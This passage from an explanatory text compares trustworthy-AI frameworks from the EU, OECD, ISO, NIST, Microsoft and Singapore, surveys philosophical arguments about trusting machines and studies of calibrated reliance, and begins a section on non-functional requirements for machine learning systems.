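| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions, and someone oversees the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resistance to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, reliability, reproducibility |
| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy, good data, controlled access to data |
| Transparency | Traceable decisions, explanations suited to the listener, telling people when they are dealing with AI |
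| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoiding unfair bias, access for disabled people, involving those affected |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, effects on society and democracy |
| Accountability | Audits, reporting of harm, handling of trade-offs, redress |

Accuracy is only one part of the second requirement. The Air Force's 1977 quality scheme similarly made it one of four criteria of reliability. The Commission values accuracy as a way to prevent unintended harm, which implies that a developer has little reason to pursue higher accuracy if it prevents no further harm.

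Several of the requirements do not describe the model itself, so testing the loan model alone could not show whether anyone oversees it or whether a rejected applicant can obtain redress. The group also listed trade-offs under accountability, so when two requirements conflict, somebody has to choose between them and be accountable for the choice.

The guidelines came with a list of questions for checking each requirement. Companies and other organisations tried out the list from June to December 2019 and gave feedback through a survey and interviews. In July 2020 the group published the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, as a document and a prototype web tool.

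The list has the same weakness as a model card because the people who fill it in are judging their own work. The guidelines also require developers to avoid unfair bias but do not specify a fairness criterion. Both the makers of COMPAS, pointing to predictive parity, and its critics, pointing to false positive rates, could have cited this requirement.

### The OECD's principles and an international definition

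In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted its own principles for trustworthy AI. The five principles are inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The OECD also made five recommendations to governments, including on research funding and skills.

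The OECD principles are shorter and more general than the EU's requirements because they are an agreement among governments. None mentions accuracy by name. The closest is the robustness principle, under which a system should function appropriately in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. In 2024 the OECD revised them to address misinformation and environmental sustainability more explicitly. It also added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that threatens to cause undue harm.

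ISO/IEC TR 24028, a 2020 technical report from two international standards bodies, defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, instead of starting from a list of values. The properties that matter therefore depend on the product and its stakeholders. The report gives examples, such as reliability, security, privacy and transparency, but as a technical report it imposes no requirements.

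Under this definition, a system must behave well and someone must be able to check that it does. A limit on the gap in false positive rates qualifies only if the lender keeps the records needed to calculate that gap.

The definition does not settle whose expectations count when they conflict, as those of judges and defendants did over COMPAS. Expectations can also be too low. A lending model might meet the expectations of a group used to poor treatment from lenders, even if most people would call the model unfair.

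### NIST's seven characteristics

At the direction of Congress, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency for measurement and standards, wrote a more detailed but voluntary framework, the *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023. Its *Executive Summary* (2023) describes two parts, one explaining what makes a system trustworthy and the other setting out four functions for managing risk: govern, map, measure and manage. "Govern" covers an organisation's rules and responsibilities at every stage. The other three apply to particular systems. The organisation maps a system's context and risks, measures those risks and then acts on the results. The framework's definition of "AI actors", the people involved, comes from the OECD.

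The chapter on trust, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics:

- A valid and reliable system does what its intended use requires, and keeps doing so over a given period and under given conditions.
- A safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- A secure and resilient system keeps out unauthorised users and withstands attacks and other unexpected events, or at least fails gracefully.
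- With an accountable and transparent system, people can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for the results.
- An explainable and interpretable system lets people learn how it works and what its outputs mean for the task.
- A privacy-enhanced system protects people's anonymity, confidentiality and control over their data.
- In a fair system, "with harmful bias managed", developers have dealt with discrimination and other harmful bias.

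NIST draws "valid and reliable" as the base for the other properties because it considers this necessary for trustworthiness. A loan model that decided each application by coin toss would treat both groups alike and be easy to explain, but nobody should rely on it.

Accuracy and robustness are both part of this base, but validity is a stricter test than either because it requires objective evidence that a system meets the needs of a specific use. The pneumonia network, for example, was not valid for deciding whom to admit to hospital, however accurate its predictions were on the test data.

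NIST also sets conditions for reporting accuracy, which a single score from a public leaderboard would not meet. Developers should consider false positive and false negative rates, test on data that represent expected conditions of use, and document the method. They may also break down results by segment of the data, as model cards do.

NIST's idea of robustness is harder to test because the system should keep potential harm to people low even in uses that nobody anticipated. The later ISO draft on neural networks is easier to apply because it requires developers to name the changes that a system should withstand.

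### Properties that support the others

In NIST's diagram, accountability and transparency form a vertical box beside the other characteristics because they relate to all of them. NIST writes that accountability presupposes transparency, since people can't effectively challenge a decision they know nothing about. A transparent system may still be inaccurate or unfair, but these faults are harder to detect without transparency. Doshi-Velez and Kim had similarly argued for explanations as a way to check properties that nobody has managed to measure.

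NIST separates three terms that many writers use interchangeably. Transparency can show what happened, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it reached that decision and what the decision means for the user. For a rejected loan application, a log might show that the model predicted a 31% risk of default and that the bank's limit was 20%. An explanation of how the system reached the decision would describe how the model combines income, debts and other inputs. The reason for the decision might be that the applicant's debts were too high for her income.

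NIST applies the term "interpretable" to the meaning of a model's output, but other researchers use it differently. Rudin, for example, calls a model interpretable if its form allows people to understand it. A buyer who asks for an "interpretable" model should define the word in the contract, or the supplier may deliver a black box with a short sentence attached to each decision.

On fairness, NIST distinguishes three sources of bias, none of which requires anyone to intend discrimination:

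- Systemic bias comes from institutions and society. Arrest records that reflect uneven policing are an example.
- Computational and statistical bias comes from data and algorithms, as when a lender has few records from group B.
- Human-cognitive bias comes from the way people interpret information, as when a judge follows a score for some defendants and ignores it for others.

Balancing a model's predictions addresses only part of this. NIST points out that a system whose predictions are reasonably balanced across groups may still be unusable for people with disabilities. It also notes that ideas of fairness differ between cultures and applications, and does not choose among the statistical criteria.

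### The weakest characteristic

NIST writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which is different from taking an average. Suppose an assessor grades a loan model from 0 to 10 and gives it 9 each for validity, security and privacy, but 3 for fairness. Raising validity to 10 would lift the average from 7.5 to 7.75 but leave the lowest grade at 3. On NIST's view, the developer should work on fairness next, even if accuracy would be easier to improve and to advertise.

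NIST does not propose grades like these, and the rule would be hard to apply literally. Nobody has established that a 9 for privacy is worth as much as a 9 for security. NIST also acknowledges that the characteristics rarely all apply in every setting. A machine that sorts letters by postal code, for example, can be trustworthy even if it gives no explanation of its decisions. An assessor therefore has to decide which characteristics matter before looking for the weakest, and a company could raise its result by leaving out any on which it scores badly. The sentence is more useful as a warning against hiding a serious fault behind good scores elsewhere.

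Improving the weakest characteristic may also make another one worse. NIST mentions conflicts between interpretability and privacy, and between accuracy and interpretability. It also notes that when data are scarce, protecting privacy can reduce accuracy, which can then affect fairness. A common way to protect privacy is to add random noise to statistics. A shift of 10 changes the count for a group of 1,000 people by 1%, but for a group of 50 by 20%. A lender that protected everyone's data equally could therefore make much worse predictions for a small group.

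Measurement can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but NIST says this does not determine how an organisation should resolve the trade-off. That decision depends on the values at stake, and the organisation should make it transparently and be able to justify it. NIST also leaves the choice of metrics and their thresholds to human judgement.

This restraint is reasonable because a framework meant for hospitals, banks and factories can't sensibly set one permitted error rate for all of them, and because the fairness theorems show that some choices are ethical and can't be made by calculation. But the judgement usually falls to the company that built or bought the system, which also bears the cost of a strict threshold. NIST calls the decision whether and how to use AI a joint responsibility of everyone involved, but it also expects developers and the organisations that use their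 systems to see the characteristics differently. Unless they agree in advance who decides, each can leave the decision to the other.

### The revision ordered in 2025

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to revise the framework. NIST reports that the revision is to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

In the chapter on trustworthiness, the passage on fairness is probably the most likely to change, because it says fairness includes concerns for "equality and equity". The instruction does not mention bias or discrimination, so fairness could remain the seventh characteristic, in different words. The instruction also gives no reason to change the framework's technical core, such as the requirement for realistic test data. But a company that used the framework to justify testing its models for group differences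 may find less support for this in the new version.

The instruction also conflicts with the OECD's 2024 revision, which the United States had supported and which gave more attention to misinformation and the environment. Both lists concern trustworthy AI, but governments disagree much more about which social effects the term should cover than about security or reliability.

NIST has worked slowly on the revision, at least in public. In slides for its advisory committee in March 2026, NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as future work. In April it announced a profile for critical infrastructure, a version of the framework adapted to operators of essential services and their industrial control systems. Sheh and Stanley (2026) describe the plan in *Concept Note*. One of their examples is a plant monitoring system that its developers have hardened against adversarial inputs and that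 operators watch for conditions outside its verified range. Another is an autonomous vehicle with backup safety systems and a controller that brings it to a safe state after a failure.

Such operators have stricter needs than most users of AI. They may require deterministic behaviour, where the same input always produces the same output, and systems that lose performance gradually and visibly instead of failing all at once. The profile should help operators state these needs in a form that suppliers can act on. Sheh and Stanley intend to use the framework's characteristics, but their note does not discuss fairness or privacy specifically, perhaps because software that balances an electricity grid makes few decisions about individuals.

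By the end of September 2026, NIST was replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, as an executive order of 29 September required. Its programme page now refers to "trustworthy SI". The page did not mention a revised framework, and none seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 version remains in use.

### From a principle to a test or a document

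Organisations that build AI need more specific instructions than a list of characteristics. Brey, Lundgren and colleagues wrote such instructions for SHERPA, an EU-funded research project, in *Guidelines for the Ethical Development of AI and Big Data Systems*. They found more than 70 existing guidelines and built on 25 of them, but took their seven requirements almost directly from the EU group. Among other changes, they moved human oversight from the first requirement to the one on accountability.

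They attached the requirements to a common development process with six phases, from understanding the business problem to putting the system into use. The first check comes before anyone collects data. A manager or ethics officer compares the purpose of the project with the seven requirements and reaches one of four results:

1. The purpose is compatible with the requirements, and the project continues.
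2. It is inherently incompatible, and the organisation ends the project.
3. It is incompatible but can change, and the organisation changes it before continuing.
4. The answer is unclear, and the project continues cautiously under close monitoring.

Covert surveillance is one of their examples of an incompatible purpose. No test of a finished model would lead to the second result, because a surveillance system can be accurate and robust and work equally well on every group.

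A second check applies to the technical goals. A bank's aim of reducing defaults may be acceptable, but its developers might plan to sort applicants into social categories that were not part of the original aim. Brey and colleagues also ask whether the budget is large enough to meet requirements such as transparency, and they include people outside the company in the usual cost-benefit analysis.

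These checks produce documented decisions rather than measurements, and a manager who would rather not cancel a project can easily choose the fourth result instead. The team acknowledge that developers probably cannot use the guidelines without further training.

The second version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, published in 2022, divides six principles into 17 goals and relies on both documents and tests. Early in a project, the team has to complete an impact assessment that describes the intended uses, the people affected and the possible harms. One fairness goal is similar quality of service for different demographic groups. To meet it, the team identifies groups that might receive worse service and sets targets for the lowest acceptable performance in any group and the largest acceptable difference between groups. It then tests the system on each group.

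Suppose a team building a speech recogniser requires it to get at least 90% of words right for every group, with accuracy differing by no more than three percentage points between groups. A recogniser that gets 96% of words right for one accent and 91% for another meets the first target but misses the second. The team should then try to improve the system, and document its reasons if a difference remains. These targets make "fair" something an engineer can check, although the people who choose them work for the company that wants to release the product.

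Singapore's AI Verify, which the government introduced in 2022, combines a software toolkit with a checklist covering 11 principles. The software can test only three of them, which are fairness, explainability and robustness. For the others, such as accountability and human oversight, a company has to supply documents about its procedures. The company then gets a report that it can show to customers. The authorities set no pass mark, so a report can be complete even if the results are poor, and they do not guarantee that a tested system is free of risk or bias.

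NIST is moving in a similar direction with *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft it published for comment in August 2026. TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. According to UMBC (2026), a university in Maryland, organisations follow four stages to design tests that fit their own objectives and risks, and the method also covers language models and AI agents. Tailored tests should reveal more about a particular use than a public benchmark does, but results from different companies will be hard to compare, a problem that shared datasets originally solved.

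### Where the frameworks differ

| Framework | Where accuracy sits | Role of trust or trustworthiness | Who decides the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines | Inside technical robustness and safety | The goal, reached by meeting all seven requirements | The organisation, through self-assessment |
| OECD principles | Not named; closest to robustness, security and safety | The goal | Nobody in the text; governments and organisations apply the principles |
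| ISO/IEC TR 24028 | Depends on what stakeholders expect | A property: expectations verifiably met | Whoever turns the expectations into requirements |
| NIST framework | Inside "valid and reliable", the base | The combined result, limited by the weakest characteristics | The organisation, by human judgement |
| Brey and colleagues | Inside technical robustness and safety | The combined result of seven requirements | Managers and ethics officers |
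| Microsoft's standard | Mostly under accountability, as fitness for purpose | Not a separate goal; the standard speaks of responsible AI | The product team, under company rules |
| AI Verify | Not one of the 11 principles; closest to robustness | The aim of testing and reporting | The company; there is no pass mark |

None of the frameworks treats accuracy as sufficient, and most don't give it its own heading. Most use "trustworthiness" as the name for the whole set of properties, although some philosophers object to applying the language of trust to machines. The frameworks don't list trust as one quality among others, unlike the software standard ISO/IEC 25010, which placed it under user satisfaction in 2011.

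The last column matters more than the position of accuracy. If one bank permits a difference of two percentage points between groups and another permits 20, both can say that they follow NIST's framework, as long as each can justify its choice. A customer comparing the banks would learn much more from the two numbers than from the framework's name. All these frameworks are voluntary, so neither bank has to publish its number unless another rule requires it, such as a provision of the EU AI Act or a clause in a contract.

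## Whether a machine can be trusted, and what makes people trust one (from 2018)

When the EU's expert group published its guidelines for trustworthy AI in April 2019, one of its members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the idea behind the title "conceptual nonsense". Other scholars agreed, though not always for the same reasons. Most draw on a distinction between trust and reliance that is older than the debate about AI.

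### Being betrayed and being disappointed

Baier observed in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that people can continue to rely on others after they stop trusting them. After someone has poisoned food in a local shop, its customers may have nowhere else to buy food. They can still rely on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's wish to make money, neither of which requires anyone to wish them well. Baier describes trust as reliance on another person's goodwill, which leaves the truster open to harm if that goodwill runs out.

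The difference shows when things go wrong. Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his daily routine. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed but not betrayed, because they relied on his habits and not on his goodwill towards them.

Baier also treats trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. B usually has some discretion over how to look after C, within limits. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if she meant it kindly. So it makes little sense to ask whether someone is trustworthy without asking what they are trusted with.

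Baier was writing about people. Applied to the loan model, her account implies that an applicant whom the model wrongly rejects can be disappointed in the model but betrayed only by the bank.

### The case against "trustworthy AI"

The first of two arguments in *No One Should Trust AI* (Bryson, 2018) is that trust holds between peers, and software is not a peer. The premise about trust looks too narrow, because patients trust surgeons and passengers trust pilots, though they are hardly equals in the operating theatre or the cockpit.

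Bryson's second argument is better. People need trust when they can't know what another party will do, but engineers can build a system so that its owners know how likely it is to do its task and investigators can find out who did what. After every fatal crash of a driverless car, she writes, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived and why it had acted that way. Society holds banks and governments to account through records, even though the people who run them also learn and act on their own and have brains that are harder to inspect than any program. She also opposes making AI systems legally responsible. Legal penalties deter people because people suffer when they lose money, liberty or status, and a machine that cannot suffer in this way would be "the ultimate shell company".

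How far this removes the need for trust depends on who has the knowledge. A manufacturer may know a model's error rate on data like its test data, but the robustness experiments showed that this rate can be a poor guide to performance in new conditions. The rejected applicant usually knows neither the error rate nor the contents of the log, so she has to depend on the bank, an auditor or a regulator. Bryson would probably accept this, since she concludes that AI should be used to make institutions more trustworthy.

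Metzinger's objection is partly about words and partly about motives. In the extracts in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he asserts that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. His one supporting argument there is that good, robust AI would make the unethical behaviour of an untrustworthy company or government more effective. That is true, but it shows only that good AI does not make the organisation using it trustworthy. The guidelines did not claim otherwise, as they apply to the organisations around a system as well as to the technology.

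Metzinger argues that industry invented the story of trustworthy AI as marketing, "a bedtime story for tomorrow's customers" (quoted in Freiman, 2022, *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*). In slides for a hearing at the European Parliament (2019), he defines ethics-washing as cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation, and counts 23 company representatives and four philosophers among the group's 52 experts. According to an account from inside the group, reported in AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, the head of an industry association had the term "red lines", meaning uses of AI that should be off limits, removed from the text. She declined to comment.

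This is fair evidence that industry influenced the document, but weaker evidence that the debate replaced regulation, because the EU later passed a binding law that drew on the guidelines. Metzinger called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, though he wasn't proud of them. A year later, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher from the group, repeated the conceptual objection in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, but called the EU's emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable".

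The most thorough version of the objection comes from Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, who compares AI with three accounts of trust. All three require that the truster has confidence in the other party, believes it competent and is vulnerable to what it does. AI can meet these conditions. The accounts differ over motive:

- On the rational account, motive is irrelevant, and trusting is a matter of predicting that the other party will perform.
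- On the affective account, which follows Baier, the trusted party must act out of goodwill and be moved by the fact that someone is counting on it.
- On the normative account, the trusted party must be able to understand what it ought to do and to take the blame if it fails.

Ryan argues that AI fails the second account because nothing matters to it, and the third because it cannot be held responsible. It meets the first account, but he denies that this account describes trust. He gives the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but it would be odd to say they trust him.

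The example is persuasive about employers. As an argument against the rational account in general, though, it comes close to assuming its conclusion, because someone who thinks trust is just well-founded prediction will say that the women do trust him to behave, but not to like them. Ryan also limits his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. The chatbots that more than a billion people now use are much more general, but the argument may well extend to them, because wider abilities do not by themselves give a system feelings or make it answerable for what it does.

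He also has a practical worry that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who build and use it. He supports this with reasoning about carmakers rather than with evidence that the phrase has had this effect. But a carmaker could try to blame a crash on the car's own decisions whether its brochure said "trustworthy" or "reliable".

Ryan wants to replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". Following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, he notes that competent people with the same evidence should agree about whether something is reliable, but may reasonably differ about whether to trust it. This point suits engineers well, because inspectors need judgements on which competent people should agree. But reliability doesn't cover everything the frameworks require. A loan model that wrongly rejects the same 30% of group B every month is perfectly predictable, yet it fails the EU's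 requirement of fairness.

### Replies that change what trust means

Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, keep the word "trust" and define it for machines. A person trusts a model if she believes it will keep to a particular contract and accepts being vulnerable if it does not. The contract can be any stated behaviour, such as accuracy on certain cases, privacy or equal treatment of groups. The model is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can keep to it.

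This makes some puzzling cases clearer. Suppose half of a credit model's applicants are salaried and half are self-employed, and the model is right for 80% of the salaried applicants and 20% of the self-employed ones. Its overall accuracy is 50%, no better than a coin flip, so nobody should trust it to be right in general. A loan officer who knows the pattern can still trust it on salaried applicants, even though knowing the pattern doesn't change the model or its overall accuracy.

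The definition also separates warranted trust from unwarranted trust. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing how well the model keeps its contract would change how much people trust it. A polished interface can produce trust that fails this condition. Jacovi and Miller mention a study in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. Distrust can also be warranted, and Jacovi and Miller consider it desirable when a model can't keep a contract that matters, because it lets people use an imperfect model safely.

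This definition probably wouldn't satisfy Baier. Jacovi and Miller accept that AI has no real intentions, but they prefer "trust" to "reliance" because users attribute intentions to AI anyway and feel betrayed when it fails them. One could object that feeling betrayed is different from being betrayed. Still, the definition provides something to test, and the word "contract" implies that the developer has an obligation, as Bryson and Ryan want.

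Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, put the obligation on the system itself. They consider accounts based on goodwill too centred on humans, because people can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and learning that cars have no psychology would not change the answer. They define trustworthiness as a strong disposition to meet one's obligations, and derive a machine's obligations from its functions.

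A machine can have a design function, which is what its makers intended it to do, and an etiological function, which is whatever things of its type have done in the past that was useful enough to explain why they still exist. Suppose a cancer-detection program cannot recognise simple tumours because its designers never meant it to. It works as designed, but programs of this type exist because they find tumours, so it fails the obligation that comes from its etiological function and is less trustworthy than a rival that finds simple tumours. When the two functions conflict, Simion and Kelp let the etiological function override the design function.

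They use this to criticise lists like the EU's seven requirements, which don't explain why they include some properties and not others. On their account, a property belongs on the list if the system needs it to fulfil its function. A credit-scoring system plausibly needs to provide explanations, since people need to know how to improve their scores. A diagnostic system may not need to give patients an account of its workings that no layperson could follow.

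The account has gaps. It is not obvious why a machine that fails to do what it is for has failed an obligation, rather than merely being defective. A new kind of system has no history from which to derive a function. A type of product can also survive for bad reasons. Lenders may keep buying a kind of loan model because it makes them money, in which case fairness to applicants might not be part of its function. Simion and Kelp say that AI should be just only insofar as justice is part of its proper functioning, but a legislator would want the requirement to hold either way. The paper drew four published commentaries, and Kelp and Simion replied to them in *Trustworthy AI* (2024). One of the four, *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), instead holds that the technology has to be reliable and the people involved have to be trustworthy.

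Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) offer a third defence in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*. They accept that trust in AI differs from trust in people, but hold that the two notions share a core. *Trust in Medical AI*, which discusses diabetes apps, describes such a core as reliance, adherence to ethical principles, and a situation in which someone is vulnerable to harm. Goodwill is then part of trust in people only. Zanotti's team want to keep the term "trustworthy AI" because it can capture the values built into a system's design and use, which "reliability" alone leaves out. In *Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI*, also from 2024, they argue that the objection depends on two assumptions, one about how trust in AI relates to trust between people and one about taking the word literally, and that rejecting either is enough to avoid the objection.

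Much of this dispute is about vocabulary, and ordinary usage is loose enough to support both sides. Freiman, who is sympathetic to the critics, expects the phrase to stay in use whatever philosophers say. Both sides can accept that a system has properties someone can check and that people must answer for it. The critics' warning still matters when somebody drafts a requirement, because "The system shall be trustworthy" leaves out what the system should be trusted with, who should be able to trust it, and who is to blame if it isn't trustworthy.

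### Acceptable risk as a substitute

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) make a different criticism, of how the EU used the word "trustworthy" after 2019. Their paper, *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, examined the Commission's 2021 proposal for the law. The Commission wanted people to trust AI so that they would use it more. Its proposal banned systems with "unacceptable" risks, required the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be "acceptable", and presented an assessment before sale as the way to ensure a high level of trustworthiness. Laux and colleagues conclude that the Commission treated a system as trustworthy if its risks were acceptable.

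They object to this partly because acceptability is a value judgement, and the proposal mostly left it to the companies that develop the systems, which gain from selling them. Experts and the public may also judge the same risk very differently. A system either passes or fails the assessment, but they think trustworthiness has to be maintained through repeated checks, communication and accountability, and that it depends on the institution using the system as well as on the system. In the Netherlands, authorities used an algorithm to predict welfare fraud in poor neighbourhoods, and in Denmark another profiled families to find vulnerable children. Both were widely criticised. Certifying the software would not have settled whether the authorities should have used algorithms for these purposes.

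In research on risk, trust in institutions correlates with acceptance of risk, but it is unclear which causes which. If people accept a technology's risks because they trust the regulator, they have to trust the law before it can create trust in AI. If they trust the regulator because they already like the technology, experience with AI will matter more than certification.

*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* interprets the law more favourably, as a system of assurances. High-risk products carry the CE mark, familiar from toys and appliances, and human overseers back it up. A buyer who can't examine a model can then depend on the mark, much as Baier's shoppers depend on the guards. This arrangement is sensible if the assessments are good, but if they are weak, the mark could raise trust in a poor system as easily as in a good one. It also does not answer the point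 about who decides what is acceptable.

### When people should follow a model

The effects of this attitude can be measured, whatever it is called. Reliance is calibrated if people depend on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones.

Suppose a loan model is right about 80 of 100 applicants. Two loan officers see its predictions and make the final yes-or-no decisions:

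| | Follows the model when it is right (80 cases) | Follows the model when it is wrong (20 cases) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Second officer | 72 | 5 | 87 |

The first officer follows the model 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, and does worse than the model alone. The second officer overrules the model in most cases where it is wrong, and together they do better than the model alone. In a survey, the first officer would probably report more trust in the model.

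Many people expected that showing users how a model works would help them judge when to rely on it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a series of preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two facts about each apartment or eight, and participants saw either its internal weights or only its predictions. The predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

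People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were better at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, such as pricing an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. The researchers suspect that having a row of numbers to take in overloaded people, so they paid less attention to how odd the apartment was.

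Explanations did help students in the LIME experiment notice that a wolf detector relied on snow, but those students had machine learning training and were judging the model as a whole. The apartment study asked members of the public to catch errors case by case, which is closer to what a loan officer does. Expertise doesn't always prevent misplaced trust either. Jacovi and Miller cite an experiment in which data scientists placed unwarranted trust in models because of interpretability tools.

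### Fluent answers

A language model's explanations are in ordinary prose, which is easier to read than a table of weights and may be more persuasive than it should be. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people who read the models' answers with the usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

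In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, people were less confident in it, agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

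*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested several features of chatbot answers with 308 participants. Like the first loan officer, people relied more on answers that came with explanations, whether the answers were correct or incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the chatbot gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The result is modest but useful, since developers can add sources. All three studies used brief tasks with little at stake for the participants, and people who work with a chatbot every day may learn how it usually behaves, or stop checking its answers.

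Jacovi and Miller would object that much of this research has too little at stake. If nothing bad happens when the model is wrong, people are not vulnerable to its mistakes, and asking whether they trust it measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. They found that only two or three of the seven language datasets in a standard collection for research on explanations combined a real risk with enough work to make a person depend on the model.

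### Using AI without trusting it

Surveys reach far more people than experiments but measure only what people report. The largest recent one is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the start of 2025. About 66% said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Willingness was higher in emerging economies (57%) than in advanced ones (39%).

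Use is therefore a poor measure of trust. Some people use a system because an employer or a public office has made the decision for them. Laux and colleagues point out that citizens often have to use public services, and pay for them, whether or not they want AI involved. Other people may use a chatbot only for small tasks, which would be reasonable.

People who say they distrust AI are not always cautious with it, however. In the same survey, 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of it. These figures are self-reported, and the survey could not establish whether the outputs were worth relying on. They do suggest that a campaign to raise trust would address the wrong problem, at least in these workplaces.

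### What a requirement about trust can ask for

A company could write the requirement "Users shall rate their trust in the loan model at four out of five or higher." This is measurable, but a better interface, longer explanations and the removal of every "I'm not sure" might help to reach the target without changing any predictions. If the model is poor, meeting the requirement does harm because it means people trust a model they shouldn't.

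A better version of the requirement would set limits on behaviour: "In a trial on past applications, loan officers shall follow at least 90% of the model's correct predictions and no more than 30% of its wrong ones." The second officer in the table would pass and the first would fail. The trial needs cases whose outcomes are known, and it should use real loan officers under normal time pressure, because the laboratory results depend heavily on who is judging and how.

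Jacovi and Miller also suggest checking whether trust is warranted. The tester measures users' trust, makes the model worse or better, and measures their trust again. If officers rate a model at four out of five, and still do after several weeks with a version that makes three times as many errors, their trust depends on something other than its performance. Such a test belongs in a trial, where the errors don't affect real applicants. But officers may learn too slowly for their trust to change during the trial, and Jacovi and Miller call the methods for evaluating warranted trust underdeveloped.

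Raising trust is a reasonable goal only once other tests have shown that the system deserves it and people still ignore its good advice. Until then, a fall in trust may be better, as it was for the people answering medical questions.

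## Engineers write the properties as non-functional requirements (from 2019)

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that turns what people need from a system into statements that developers can build to and testers can check, such as "loan officers shall follow no more than 30% of the model's wrong predictions". By 2019 its researchers had worked on non-functional requirements for about forty years, nearly always for software without machine learning. Jennifer Horkoff, a researcher in Gothenburg, warned that year that much of this knowledge might not carry over to machine learning. Engineers had only a fragmented understanding of what the old terms meant for a learned system. They didn't know how the choice of learning algorithm affects the other qualities, or how the quality of a model combines with that of the ordinary code around it. Andreas Vogelsang and Markus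 Borg interviewed four data scientists the same year and concluded that engineers should write requirements for the data as well as for the system.

### One word for data, model and system

Habibullah and Horkoff interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in industry to find out what engineers were doing in practice, and reported the results in *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning* (2021). Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff then added a survey and published it with the interviews in 2023 under the same main title.

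Their interviewees gave examples of old terms with new meanings. Programmers maintain ordinary software by correcting and extending its code, but a developer who trains a better model throws the old one away. Developers therefore maintain the pipeline, the chain of programs that prepares the data and trains each new model. Another interviewee named retrainability, a requirement that ordinary software does not have. Somebody has to specify when and how to retrain the model, and on which data.

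The same requirement can mean different things for different parts of a machine learning system. *A Framework for Managing Quality Requirements for Machine Learning-Based Software Systems* (Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff, 2024) distinguishes the training data, the pipeline, the model, its results and the system as a whole. If a bank asks for a loan system that is "99.9% reliable", this could mean that at most one training record in 1,000 is corrupt, that the pipeline almost always produces a working model, that the model returns a prediction whenever the software requests one, or that the whole service almost never crashes. The system could meet all four requirements and still turn away the wrong people, because none of them concerns whether the predictions are right.

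Practitioners disagreed on where to place requirements. Eight of the ten interviewees defined them for the model, but 21 of 29 survey respondents defined them for the whole system. Only three respondents defined them for the data, which is worrying because the snow in the wolf pictures and the intensive care that helped asthmatics survive were both features of the training data. A requirement on the data might have exposed them before anyone trained a model.

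### What practitioners rank highest

The survey ran from September 2021 to April 2022. Respondents rated 25 requirements from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important), and the researchers analysed up to 30 responses to each question. These are the average ratings for ten of the 25:

| Requirement | Academia | Industry | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.25 | 4.67 | 4.13 |
| Reliability | 4.17 | 4.67 | 4.38 |
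| Integrity | 4.08 | 4.56 | 3.88 |
| Security | 3.83 | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| Traceability | 3.67 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Trust | 3.67 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
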